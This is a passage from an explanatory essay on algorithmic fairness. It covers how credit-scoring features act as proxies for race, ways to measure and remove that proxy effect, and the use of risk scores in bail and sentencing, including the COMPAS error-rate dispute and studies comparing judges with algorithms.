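A model may have enough information to infer an applicant's race without doing so. Training it to predict default favours inferring race only if race carries information about default that the other features lack. Whether race does, and how much of a feature's predictive power comes from its correlation with race, depends on the data.

### What counts as a proxy

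The loosest definition of a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected characteristic. This includes income, savings, job history and nearly everything else a lender would want to know, so banning proxies in this sense would come close to banning credit scoring.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) adds a second condition, that the proxy must causally influence the model's output. Its example is a bank in an area with two mostly White zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends only in the White zip codes, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one zip code of each kind, perhaps because both are suburbs, an applicant's zip code still predicts their race, but the bank's rule is unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues therefore look for a step inside the program whose result predicts race and can be predicted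 from race.

Looking inside the program also exposes a bank that hides its discrimination. It could favour the White zip codes, then make offers to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its offers might be spread evenly by race, but few of the Black applicants who got one would accept it. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, extend the approach to models that add up weighted features, as many credit scores do. Neither method determines whether a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave that to human judgement, since the law may excuse a proxy that a business needs.

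The Federal Reserve's definition is much narrower. As Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, explains, it counts a feature as a proxy only if the feature predicts default entirely through its link to the group. Among people of the same race, in other words, the feature would have to be useless:

P(default | feature, race) = P(default | race).

A feature with even a little predictive power of its own is not a proxy in this sense, however clearly it reveals race.

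These definitions can give opposite answers about the same feature. Suppose most residents of a zip code are Black, and residents of every race there default somewhat more often than people elsewhere. The zip code is a proxy under the first definition but not under the Federal Reserve's. Under the definition used by Datta and colleagues, it depends on how the model uses the zip code. Most useful features probably have some predictive power of their own and some that comes from their correlation with race or sex, so an estimate of how much comes from each is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

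### Measuring the proxy effect

The estimate comes from a standard result in statistics about leaving a variable out of a model. Let *w* be a feature and let *A* be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that default depends on both:

default = α + β*w* + γ*A* + noise.

Suppose also that *A* rises with *w* at the rate δ:

*A* = κ + δ*w* + other noise, unrelated to *w*.

A lender that deletes *A* can fit only a relationship between default and *w*. Putting the second equation into the first shows what it will find:

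default = (α + γκ) + (β + γδ)*w* + noise.

The slope on *w* is now β + γδ, where β is the feature's own relationship with default and γδ is the proxy effect that comes from leaving out the group variable. With β = 0.02, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the slope is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04, so half of it is proxy effect.

Suppose half of the applicants live in zip codes on a list, and let *w* be 1 for them and 0 for the rest. The default rates below fit the same three numbers.

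| | Outside the listed zip codes | Inside the listed zip codes |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate of people not in group A | 5% | 7% |
| Default rate of people in group A | 10% | 12% |
| Share of residents in group A | 10% | 50% |
| Default rate of all residents | 5.5% | 9.5% |

Living in the listed zip codes is associated with 2 percentage points of extra risk in both groups. A model that omits race adds 4 points instead, because more of the residents there are from group A, which has a higher average risk. The model overstates the risk of residents there who are not in group A (9.5 percent instead of 7) and understates the risk of everyone in group A, especially those who live elsewhere.

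The proxy effect can also work in the other direction. Suppose part-time workers default 2 percentage points more often than full-time workers of the same sex, women default 3 points less often than men with the same hours, and the share of women is 50 points higher among part-time workers. A model that ignores sex gives part-time work a slope of 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.005. It then underestimates the risk of lending to men who work part-time, because so many part-time workers are women, and overestimates the risk of lending to women who work full-time.

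The calculation separates two sources of predictive power, but it does not show what causes either. The 5-point difference between the groups could reflect savings, insecure jobs, worse loan terms or anything else the lender has not measured. The 2 points attached to the zip codes could result from segregation, if segregation left those places with fewer jobs. So a feature with no proxy effect may still reflect past discrimination, and whether using it would be wrong is a separate question.

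### Removing the proxy effect

In a 2020 law-review article, Prince and Schwarcz warned that the problem would grow as models became more capable and had more data. One of their suggestions is that the law could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of features other than the protected ones. A method for doing so already existed. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed that developers put the protected characteristic into the model during training and neutralize it afterwards:

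1. Fit the model with race included, so that the zip code gets its own slope of 0.02 and race gets 0.05.
2. When scoring applicants, give everyone the same value for race, namely the average for the population. In the example this is 0.3, because 30 percent of all applicants are in group A.

Race then has no effect on how anyone ranks, and the zip code counts only for what it predicts among people of the same race. The table compares this policy with the two simpler ones.

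| | Outside the listed zip codes | Inside the listed zip codes | Average for group A | Average for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 5.5% | 9.5% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Prediction without race | 5.5% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| Prediction with Pope and Sydnor's method | 6.5% | 8.5% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Prediction without race or zip code | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The method cuts the gap between the two groups' average predictions from 1.9 points to about 1. Dropping the zip code would close the gap but leave the lender with no information about risk. Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method's advantage over banning contentious features with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to predict which unemployed people will run out of benefits.

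All three models in the table underestimate the risk of group A, and Pope and Sydnor's method underestimates it by more than leaving out race does. A lender using their method would lose more on loans to group A than it expected and make up the difference on loans to other borrowers.

The lender also needs to know the race of its past borrowers. Outside the mortgage market, it usually doesn't have this information and has to estimate race from surnames and addresses. These estimates can make racial disparities look larger or smaller than they are. They are least useful for testing zip codes, because the estimate of race already depends on where the person lives.

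### The insurance score test

The best-known use of this kind of test was on car insurance. American insurers use scores based on credit history to predict claims, citing evidence that people with poor credit records claim more. Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, whether the scores were a proxy for race. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found large racial differences. Among African American customers, 26 percent had scores in the lowest tenth and 3 percent in the highest. Their median score was at the 23rd percentile of all customers, and the Hispanic median was at the 32nd.

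To look for a proxy effect, the FTC first calculated how much adding the scores to a risk model changed each group's predicted claims. It then repeated the calculation with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in the model. The proxy effect was the part of the change that disappeared.

| | African Americans | Hispanics |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in predicted risk from using scores | 10% | 4.2% |
| The same, with race, ethnicity and income in the model | 8.9% | 3.5% |
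| Proxy effect | 1.1% | 0.7% |

About a ninth of the rise for African Americans and a sixth of the rise for Hispanics therefore came from the scores acting as a proxy for race or ethnicity. The scores also predicted claims among people of the same race or ethnicity, which they could not have done if they were only a proxy for it.

The FTC had concluded that insurance scores had little effect as a proxy for race, but the Consumer Federation of America (2007) reported that the FTC's study had found them to be a proxy. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a proxy, because a score can differ greatly between racial groups while owing little of its predictive power to race. The whole 10 percent increase matters to an African American driver who pays it, and removing the proxy effect would cut it by only about 1 point. The FTC tried several ways to build a score that predicted well and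 had smaller racial differences, including one that used data from White customers only. None of them worked, as one would expect if the proxy effect accounts for so little of the gap.

The consumer groups' complaint about the data is more serious. According to insideARM, a trade news site for the debt-collection industry, the records covered 2000 and 2001 and came from five insurers with 27 percent of the market. The Consumer Federation of America said the industry had handpicked the records. Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five commissioners, dissented because she distrusted the integrity of the dataset. The small proxy effect was therefore found in old insurance data that the insurers supplied, and a loan model with thousands of features could easily behave differently.

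The study also left most of the racial difference in scores unexplained. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income moved the African American median only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th. The FTC had no data on the customers' own incomes or wealth.

### Testing whether a feature reveals the group

Nirek Sharma, who works for the online lending company Upstart, objects that the Federal Reserve's definition depends on the outcome being predicted, so the same feature could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud. In a paper from November 2026, he proposes a test that needs no repayment data. It flags a feature if, among people with any one value or range of values, the share who belong to the group reaches a threshold *T*.

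A fixed threshold, such as 95 percent, would almost never flag features that reveal membership of a small group. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, *B*, which is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. If the group's share of the population is π, then

*T* = *B*π/(1 − π + *B*π).

With *B* = 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up 50 percent of the population, 83 percent for one that makes up 20 percent, and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent.

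Testing each value of a feature is useful mainly because it finds values that reveal group membership but that an overall correlation misses. In one simulation, a group made up 20 percent of the population but about 91 percent of the people in one narrow range of a feature. The test flagged that range, even though the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02 because the range lay in the middle of the scale. On public census data, the test flagged "husband" as a marker for men, "wife" for women, and birth in Jamaica or Haiti for Black people.

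This test can disagree completely with the one based on slopes. In the zip code example, members of group A are 50 percent of the residents in the listed areas and 30 percent of all applicants. Living in a listed area is therefore evidence of strength 2.3 for membership in group A, far below the threshold of 19, so the zip codes pass even though half of their slope is proxy effect. The value "husband" identifies men almost perfectly, so it fails. But if men and women who are otherwise alike default at the same rate, γ is zero and "husband" has no proxy effect.

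Sharma's test suits a lender that wants to be sure no single feature could serve as a proxy for race or sex. It does not show whether a model's predictions depend on such a proxy, which matters for explaining a racial gap in approvals. It also checks only one feature at a time, as Sharma acknowledges. The zip code, employer and bank from the start of this section would all pass because each has a strength of 3, although their combined strength is 27.

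Lenders would choose the threshold *B* themselves. Sharma notes that credit scores clearly differ between demographic groups but that the industry has agreed to accept them, and he suggests using such features as reference points. A lender that followed this advice would set *B* so that its existing practice passed.

When a feature fails the test, Sharma would adjust it instead of deleting it. A second model uses the remaining features to shift each person's value, so that no range of the adjusted feature reveals as much about group membership. He tried this on a model that used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. With *B* lowered to 3, the test flagged education, because people without a high-school diploma disproportionately belonged to a category called "some other race". Deleting education reduced the model's score from 0.896 to 0.887, where 0.5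 is chance. One version of the adjustment avoided between 51 and 89 percent of that loss, depending on how strongly it hid race. None of the experiments used loan data. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

### Do better models work by recovering race?

A more powerful model could widen racial gaps by inferring race from combinations of permitted features. It could also widen them without using race, by finding patterns in default that a simpler model misses. In an invented example of the second case, 300 borrowers have had zero, one or two late bills, with 100 borrowers in each group, and their default rates are the same whatever their race.

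| Late bills | Actual default rate | Straight-line prediction | Correction by a flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3% | up 1 point |
| 1 | 6% | 8% | down 2 points |
| 2 | 14% | 13% | up 1 point |

Suppose 100 of the borrowers belong to a minority, of whom 40 have no late bills, 20 have one and 40 have two. Among the other 200, the numbers are 60, 80 and 60. A lender that switches to the flexible model will lower its risk estimate for 20 percent of the minority and 40 percent of everyone else. The average estimate rises by 0.4 points for the minority and falls by 0.2 for the others. Race adds no information here, so the flexible model's advantage cannot come from using a proxy for race.

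Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tried to find out which explanation fits American mortgages. They compared logit, a standard statistical formula, with machine-learning methods such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. None of the models they compared for a lender's use included race. In a VoxEU article based on a 2018 version of the study, the same researchers report results for about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. The random forest estimated a lower risk than logit for about 65 percent of White and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

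They then split the gain in accuracy into two steps, first adding race to the logit model and then replacing that model with a random forest that also included race. If the random forest's advantage came from inferring borrowers' race, adding race to the logit model should have produced nearly all of the gain. It produced less than 10 percent of it on each of three measures of accuracy. Reversing the steps would change the figure but, according to the researchers, not the conclusion.

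This is good evidence that the improvement came mostly from modelling default better. It is less direct evidence about the racial gap, since a small part of the gain in accuracy could account for a large part of the gap. The published study also modelled what lenders would charge, and it attributes the increase in interest-rate differences mainly to greater flexibility. But the data cover only mortgages that lenders had approved, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

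In the researchers' model of the market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between and within groups, but more members of disadvantaged groups got a mortgage. A regulator would therefore conclude that the new models had helped these groups if it looked only at approvals, and that they had hurt them if it looked only at prices.

### Scores that are too noisy

More approvals for disadvantaged groups make sense if the old scores were especially imprecise for them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that American lenders have historically served poorly. They attribute most of this imprecision to credit records that often contain too little information about these borrowers, and much less of it to leaving race out of the scoring formula.

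Noise can harm a group even if its members repay as often as everyone else. Suppose that in each of two groups, as in the phone-battery example, half the borrowers are steady (a 5 percent default rate) and half are not (20 percent). A score classifies 90 percent of the first group correctly, but only 60 percent of the second.

| | First group: 90% classified correctly | Second group: 60% classified correctly |
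|---|---|---|
| Default rate among people with good scores | 6.5% | 11% |
| Default rate among people with bad scores | 18.5% | 14% |

With the earlier cut-off of 12.5 percent, the lender approves half of each group, but it refuses 10 percent of the steady people in the first group and 40 percent of those in the second. A more cautious lender with a cut-off of 10 percent would still approve half of the first group but refuse everyone in the second. With a generous cut-off of 17.6 percent, the noise would help the second group, because even its members with bad scores would get loans.

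A better model for the second group would move that group's numbers towards those of the first. The cautious lender would now give loans to half of the group. But a lender that set its prices by risk would charge the people with bad scores considerably more than before. This could partly explain why machine learning both raised approvals and widened interest-rate differences in the mortgage study.

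Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the scores equally precise for all groups would roughly halve the disparities that disadvantaged groups face in approval rates and in how often loans go to the wrong people. The estimate comes from a model of the mortgage market, since nobody has made the change in practice. It suggests that much of the racial gap comes from a lack of information about minority borrowers and could shrink if lenders knew more about them.

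Other figures also suggest that ordinary credit scores could be much better. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimates that 11 percent of American consumers have no score. They are disproportionately young, poor or from minority groups. A widely used score puts 41 percent of consumers in the wrong risk category when judged against a machine-learning model that predicts default substantially better. During the housing crisis of 2007 to 2009, mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high scores.

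Adding data may therefore help these borrowers more than deleting features that correlate with race. Phone records are one possible source, since the models Björkegren and Grissen built from them predicted well even for people without a credit history. But phone use could easily correlate with race or sex too, so a lender that added such records would have to test them for proxy effects.

### A disputed predictor: the borrower's college

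The online lender Earnest, which refinances student loans, used a feature called the Cohort Default Rate. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Paul Hastings, describe it as an average rate of loan defaults at a particular college. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could therefore get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office investigated and alleged that the feature had led to disparate outcomes for the state's consumers. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against these outcomes in its algorithm and its human underwriters' decisions, and that some of its notices to rejected applicants were inaccurate or too vague. The groups said to be affected were Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. In July 2025, before the 2026 change to federal credit rules, Earnest agreed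 to a $2.5 million settlement. According to the office, Earnest will stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a "Knockout Rule" based on immigration status.

The two practices have little in common statistically. The immigration rule was a condition for getting a loan, and applying it didn't require a correlation. The Cohort Default Rate is a plausible predictor of default because colleges differ in their graduates' earnings, their dropout rates and how much family money their students can fall back on, all of which probably affect repayment.

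The default rate at a borrower's college can track race and also help predict default, so it need not be a meaningless correlation, like the charged phone, or just a hidden race variable. To measure how much of its predictive power came from race, Earnest would have had to compare borrowers of the same race from different colleges. If those from colleges with high default rates still defaulted more often, the feature had predictive power beyond race. The allegation about disparate outcomes does not depend on the answer, and no court examined it because the case settled.

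A college's default rate is also a crude feature, even if it predicts well. At an imaginary college, a third of the borrowers trained as nurses and default 4 percent of the time, while the others default 16 percent of the time, so the college's rate is 12 percent. A lender that knows only the college will treat the nurses as three times as risky as they are. If it used each borrower's degree and current income instead, it could approve the nurses and might also predict default more accurately.

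## Sentencing and bail: from a risk score to a decision

A lender can calculate its cut-off from what it earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. A judge has no such figures when told that a defendant has a 30 percent risk of committing a crime before trial. Even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated, the judge must decide how bad it would be to jail someone who would have done no harm, and how bad it would be to release someone who goes on to offend.

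### From a probability to a threshold

Let *D* be the harm of detaining a harmless person and *R* the harm of releasing someone who reoffends, and assume that detention prevents the offence. Detaining a person with risk *p* then does less harm on average than releasing them when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

*p* > *D*/(*D* + *R*).

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If jailing a harmless person is ten times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Any threshold also implies a weighting of the two harms. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 30 percent treats a needless detention as less than half as bad as an offence, whether or not anyone there has made that comparison.

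Forecasts of 91 percent are rare. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on the records of defendants arrested in New York City. The 1 percent it rated riskiest had an average predicted risk of 62.6 percent, mainly of missing a court date. A court that used the ten-to-one ratio would release the typical member of even this group. Of those in the group whom judges released, 4.8 percent later committed murder, rape or robbery. To justify jailing the whole group on the basis of that figure, a court would have to count about 20 needless detentions as no worse than one such crime.

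Risk tools often come with a threshold already chosen. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky's 2011 score ran from 0 to 24 points, where 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. From June of that year, the state recommended that judges not require low- or moderate-risk defendants to pay money bail to leave jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls such advice a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Another state could accept all of Kentucky's predictions but recommend against money bail only for scores below 10.

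A threshold also means little if the risk estimates are wrong. Wang and colleagues discuss the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial risk score. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, so courts there detain too many people.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Coston later tested. Courts used it in bail decisions, and that July the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*. ProPublica's reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. They treated both medium and high scores as high risk.

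| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share of flagged people who had a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS did not flag | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS flagged | 44.9% | 23.5% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because the false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same for both races, since roughly 60 percent of the flagged people in each group were arrested again. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) notes that the overall error rate was also similar for both groups.

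Both sides had their figures right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict with an identity that holds for any method of flagging people:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the base rate, and FPR is the false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score does not flag.

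The identity comes from counting people. A share *p*(1 − FNR) of a group are flagged and reoffend. For each of these people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who do not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of the people who do not reoffend.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people.

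| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged people | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders (the false negative rate, or FNR), but its false positive rates are far apart. In Broward County, the groups also differed in PPV and FNR. If White defendants had had the Black base rate of reoffending but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would have been about 38 percent. If Black defendants had had the White base rate and kept their own PPV and FNR, theirs would have fallen to about 27 percent. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for 15 to 17 points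 of the 21-point gap in false positive rates.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who do not. In a calibrated score, a group's average equals its base rate, so

*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

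If two groups have the same *x* and the same *y*, they must also have the same *p*, unless prediction is perfect, with *x* equal to 0 and *y* equal to 1. The proof does not depend on how anyone produced the scores, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same conflict.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

False positive rates can differ between groups even without a spurious correlation in the data. Suppose that in both of two groups, people with several past convictions reoffend 60 percent of the time and everyone else 20 percent. Three quarters of group A have several convictions, compared with a quarter of group B. A court that flags everyone with several convictions is using a real and stable correlation that is the same in both groups. Its false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but are flagged, is 60 percent in group A and 14 percent in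 group B.

To bring group A down to 14 percent, the court would have to release about three quarters of the people in group A with several convictions, while still detaining everyone in group B with the same record. Many of ProPublica's critics consider this the real unfairness, because it would treat equally risky people differently based on their group.

The critics also point out that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If the police arrested another 500 people from group A who had no convictions and no chance of reoffending, group A's false positive rate would fall from 60 to 30 percent. The court would still treat the original thousand as before, and the new arrests would hardly make the system fairer. The philosopher Brian Hedden made a more general argument in 2021 by imagining people who each carry a coin with a known bias. Someone who predicts each toss from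 the coin's bias alone treats everybody fairly, but the error rates can still differ between two rooms of people.

Wang and colleagues instead think the proofs express a well-known point, that a system will be unjust if it considers only how people differ now and ignores why. Calibration cannot show whether past policing gave group A its longer records, and if arrests are a flawed record of offending, the base rates may be wrong too. Narayanan takes a middle position. He, Barocas and Moritz Hardt argue in their textbook that unequal error rates are a useful warning that the whole decision process may discriminate, but that developers should not make equal rates a target.

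That position fits the arithmetic best. The false positive rates show which group a low threshold harms more, but not that COMPAS misjudged anyone's risk. In the example with convictions, a court with a threshold of 50 percent jails 300 harmless people from group A and 100 from group B. Under the ten-to-one ratio, it would jail nobody from either group, since no one's risk exceeds 60 percent. So a court can reduce the disparity without using race if it is willing to release more people who will reoffend.

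### Forecasts and the effects of a decision

The threshold formula assumes that a court has two options and knows what detention does. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that some decisions require little more than a forecast. In their example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

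In their notation, *X*₀ is the decision, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff. The value of changing the decision is

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + ∂π/∂*Y* × ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀.

The term ∂π/∂*X*₀ is the direct benefit of the action, such as staying dry, and its size depends on *Y*, which has to be forecast. The remaining term is the benefit of changing *Y* itself. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀ is zero. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so any benefit must come from its effect on the rain.

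Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement, which is painful and takes months to help. They predicted which older American patients would die too soon to benefit. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24 percent died between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, and including those deaths would have mixed a causal question into the prediction.

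"Prediction Policy Problems" also lists bail as a prediction problem, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which takes only a forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Detention does affect whether someone commits a crime before trial, so the comparison holds only if the predicted outcome, *Y*, is what the defendant would do if released, which detention doesn't change. A forecast of *Y* is then enough to choose between jail and release, as long as there are no other options and nothing after the trial matters.

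Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem in which one can choose the best action without causal knowledge. Courts have other options, such as texting people reminders of their court dates.

| | Forgets appointments | Plans to flee |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of missing court after an ordinary release | 40% | 30% |
| Risk of missing court with reminders | 15% | 30% |

A court with a threshold of 35 percent would jail the forgetful defendant and release the one who plans to flee. Both forecasts are correct. But the score estimates only

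P(missing court | ordinary release),

and the court needs the same probability for every action it could take. Once it can send reminders, the person with the lower score is the more worrying of the two.

Effects after the trial can also reverse a decision. If jailing someone prevents 0.10 offences before trial but makes them lose their job and leads to 0.15 offences afterwards, detention increases crime even though the forecast was accurate. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make reoffending more likely. But in a study of sentencing in Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that incarceration reduced reoffending, on balance, for up to seven years after sentencing. The effect probably depends on the place and on the people for whom jailing is a close call, and a risk score does not measure it.

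Medicine has the same problem. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will do badly, the patient may do badly as a result, which makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that hospitals should judge a model less by its predictive performance and more by how it changes treatment and patients' outcomes.

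### Why formulas usually beat experts

Researchers have been comparing the forecasts of formulas and experts for about a century. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men.

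| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method gave a prediction for everyone. Later research mostly supports him. A review from 2000 covered 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules. The rules were clearly better in 46 percent, about as good in 48 percent, and clearly worse in under 6 percent.

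Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. They count each case as a success or failure and then average over all of them. Consider 100 defendants with identical files, of whom 30 will reoffend. A common measure of error squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for people who reoffend and 0 for the others. Forecasting 30 percent for everyone gives an average error of

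0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21,

and no other single forecast does better. A judge who says 10 percent for half of these people and 50 percent for the other half, for reasons unrelated to what they will do, has an average error of 0.25.

To predict better than the formula, the judge must notice something relevant that is not in the file. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made this subject famous, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions, but his answer was to count how often they are right when they claim to have spotted one.

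Recht stresses that the argument assumes a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable information, and a future that resembles the past. A judge may also care about benefits that nobody records, and a defendant cares more about their own case than about the average.

The argument does not support elaborate software either. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula with two features predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. They also asked 400 people recruited online to make predictions from short descriptions of real defendants. Their predictions were 62 percent accurate, against 65 percent for COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a replication with similar results, but algorithms beat people on three other sets of data. The gap was especially clear when participants did not immediately learn whether each answer was right,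 and judges seldom get such prompt feedback.

### Judges compared with an algorithm

Comparing an algorithm with real bail judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this by using differences in strictness between judges in the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there are assigned cases mostly according to who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If strict judges ranked people by risk as the algorithm does, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release.

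Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed more defendants than those in the most lenient fifth. They could have made all these extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges had a detention rate 13 percentage points higher and reduced failures to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider, by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate 6.3 points, or a 32.9 percent reduction by raising it 13 points.

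This comparison is convincing because it uses only people whom some judges released, so their behaviour is on record. The study's best-known figures come from a more speculative simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. The algorithm could cut crime by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but they got broadly similar results under quite extreme alternative assumptions. They found that the algorithm could reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail at the same time.

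The judges' main fault seems to have been inconsistency. When the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict what judges would decide, following its predictions led to better decisions than the judges had made. Whatever led a judge to depart from the usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, was mostly noise. A hiring model can outperform the hurried recruiters it copies for the same reason.

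Judges could also have other goals or use information missing from the data. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) describes a test by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for both. It counts a judge as mistaken only if no set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions, could explain the judge's choices. According to Courthouse News, Rambachan found that at least 20 percent of New York judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The article also says that algorithms would be 20 percent more accurate, but this does not follow because the figure is a minimum share of judges.

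### When judges can overrule the score

Judges usually see a score and then make the decision themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges often overruled the algorithm. It compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict equally well. The comparison again relies on the nearly random assignment of cases.

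On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm also narrowed the gap in release rates between White and non-White defendants who posed the same risk. These judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after someone from an unrelated case they had heard was arrested for a serious violent crime.

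By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so a bad override is fairly clearly a mistake. But sentencing has several purposes, so judges may have good reasons to reject a score. In the early 2000s Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cut-off with otherwise nearly identical people just above it. The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison for those just below, who were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail and received sentences about 23 percent shorter. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people with this recommendation.

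Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing how outcomes changed for offenders it covered and for those it did not. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

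Age explains part of this disappointing result. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Full compliance would have raised it by 15, so the judges were declining to act fully on a real correlation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

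Stevenson and Doleac suspect that some of what looked like bad prediction in the New York study was leniency of this kind. That is plausible for New York but less so for the mid-Atlantic city, where the judges performed similarly across defendants of different ages.

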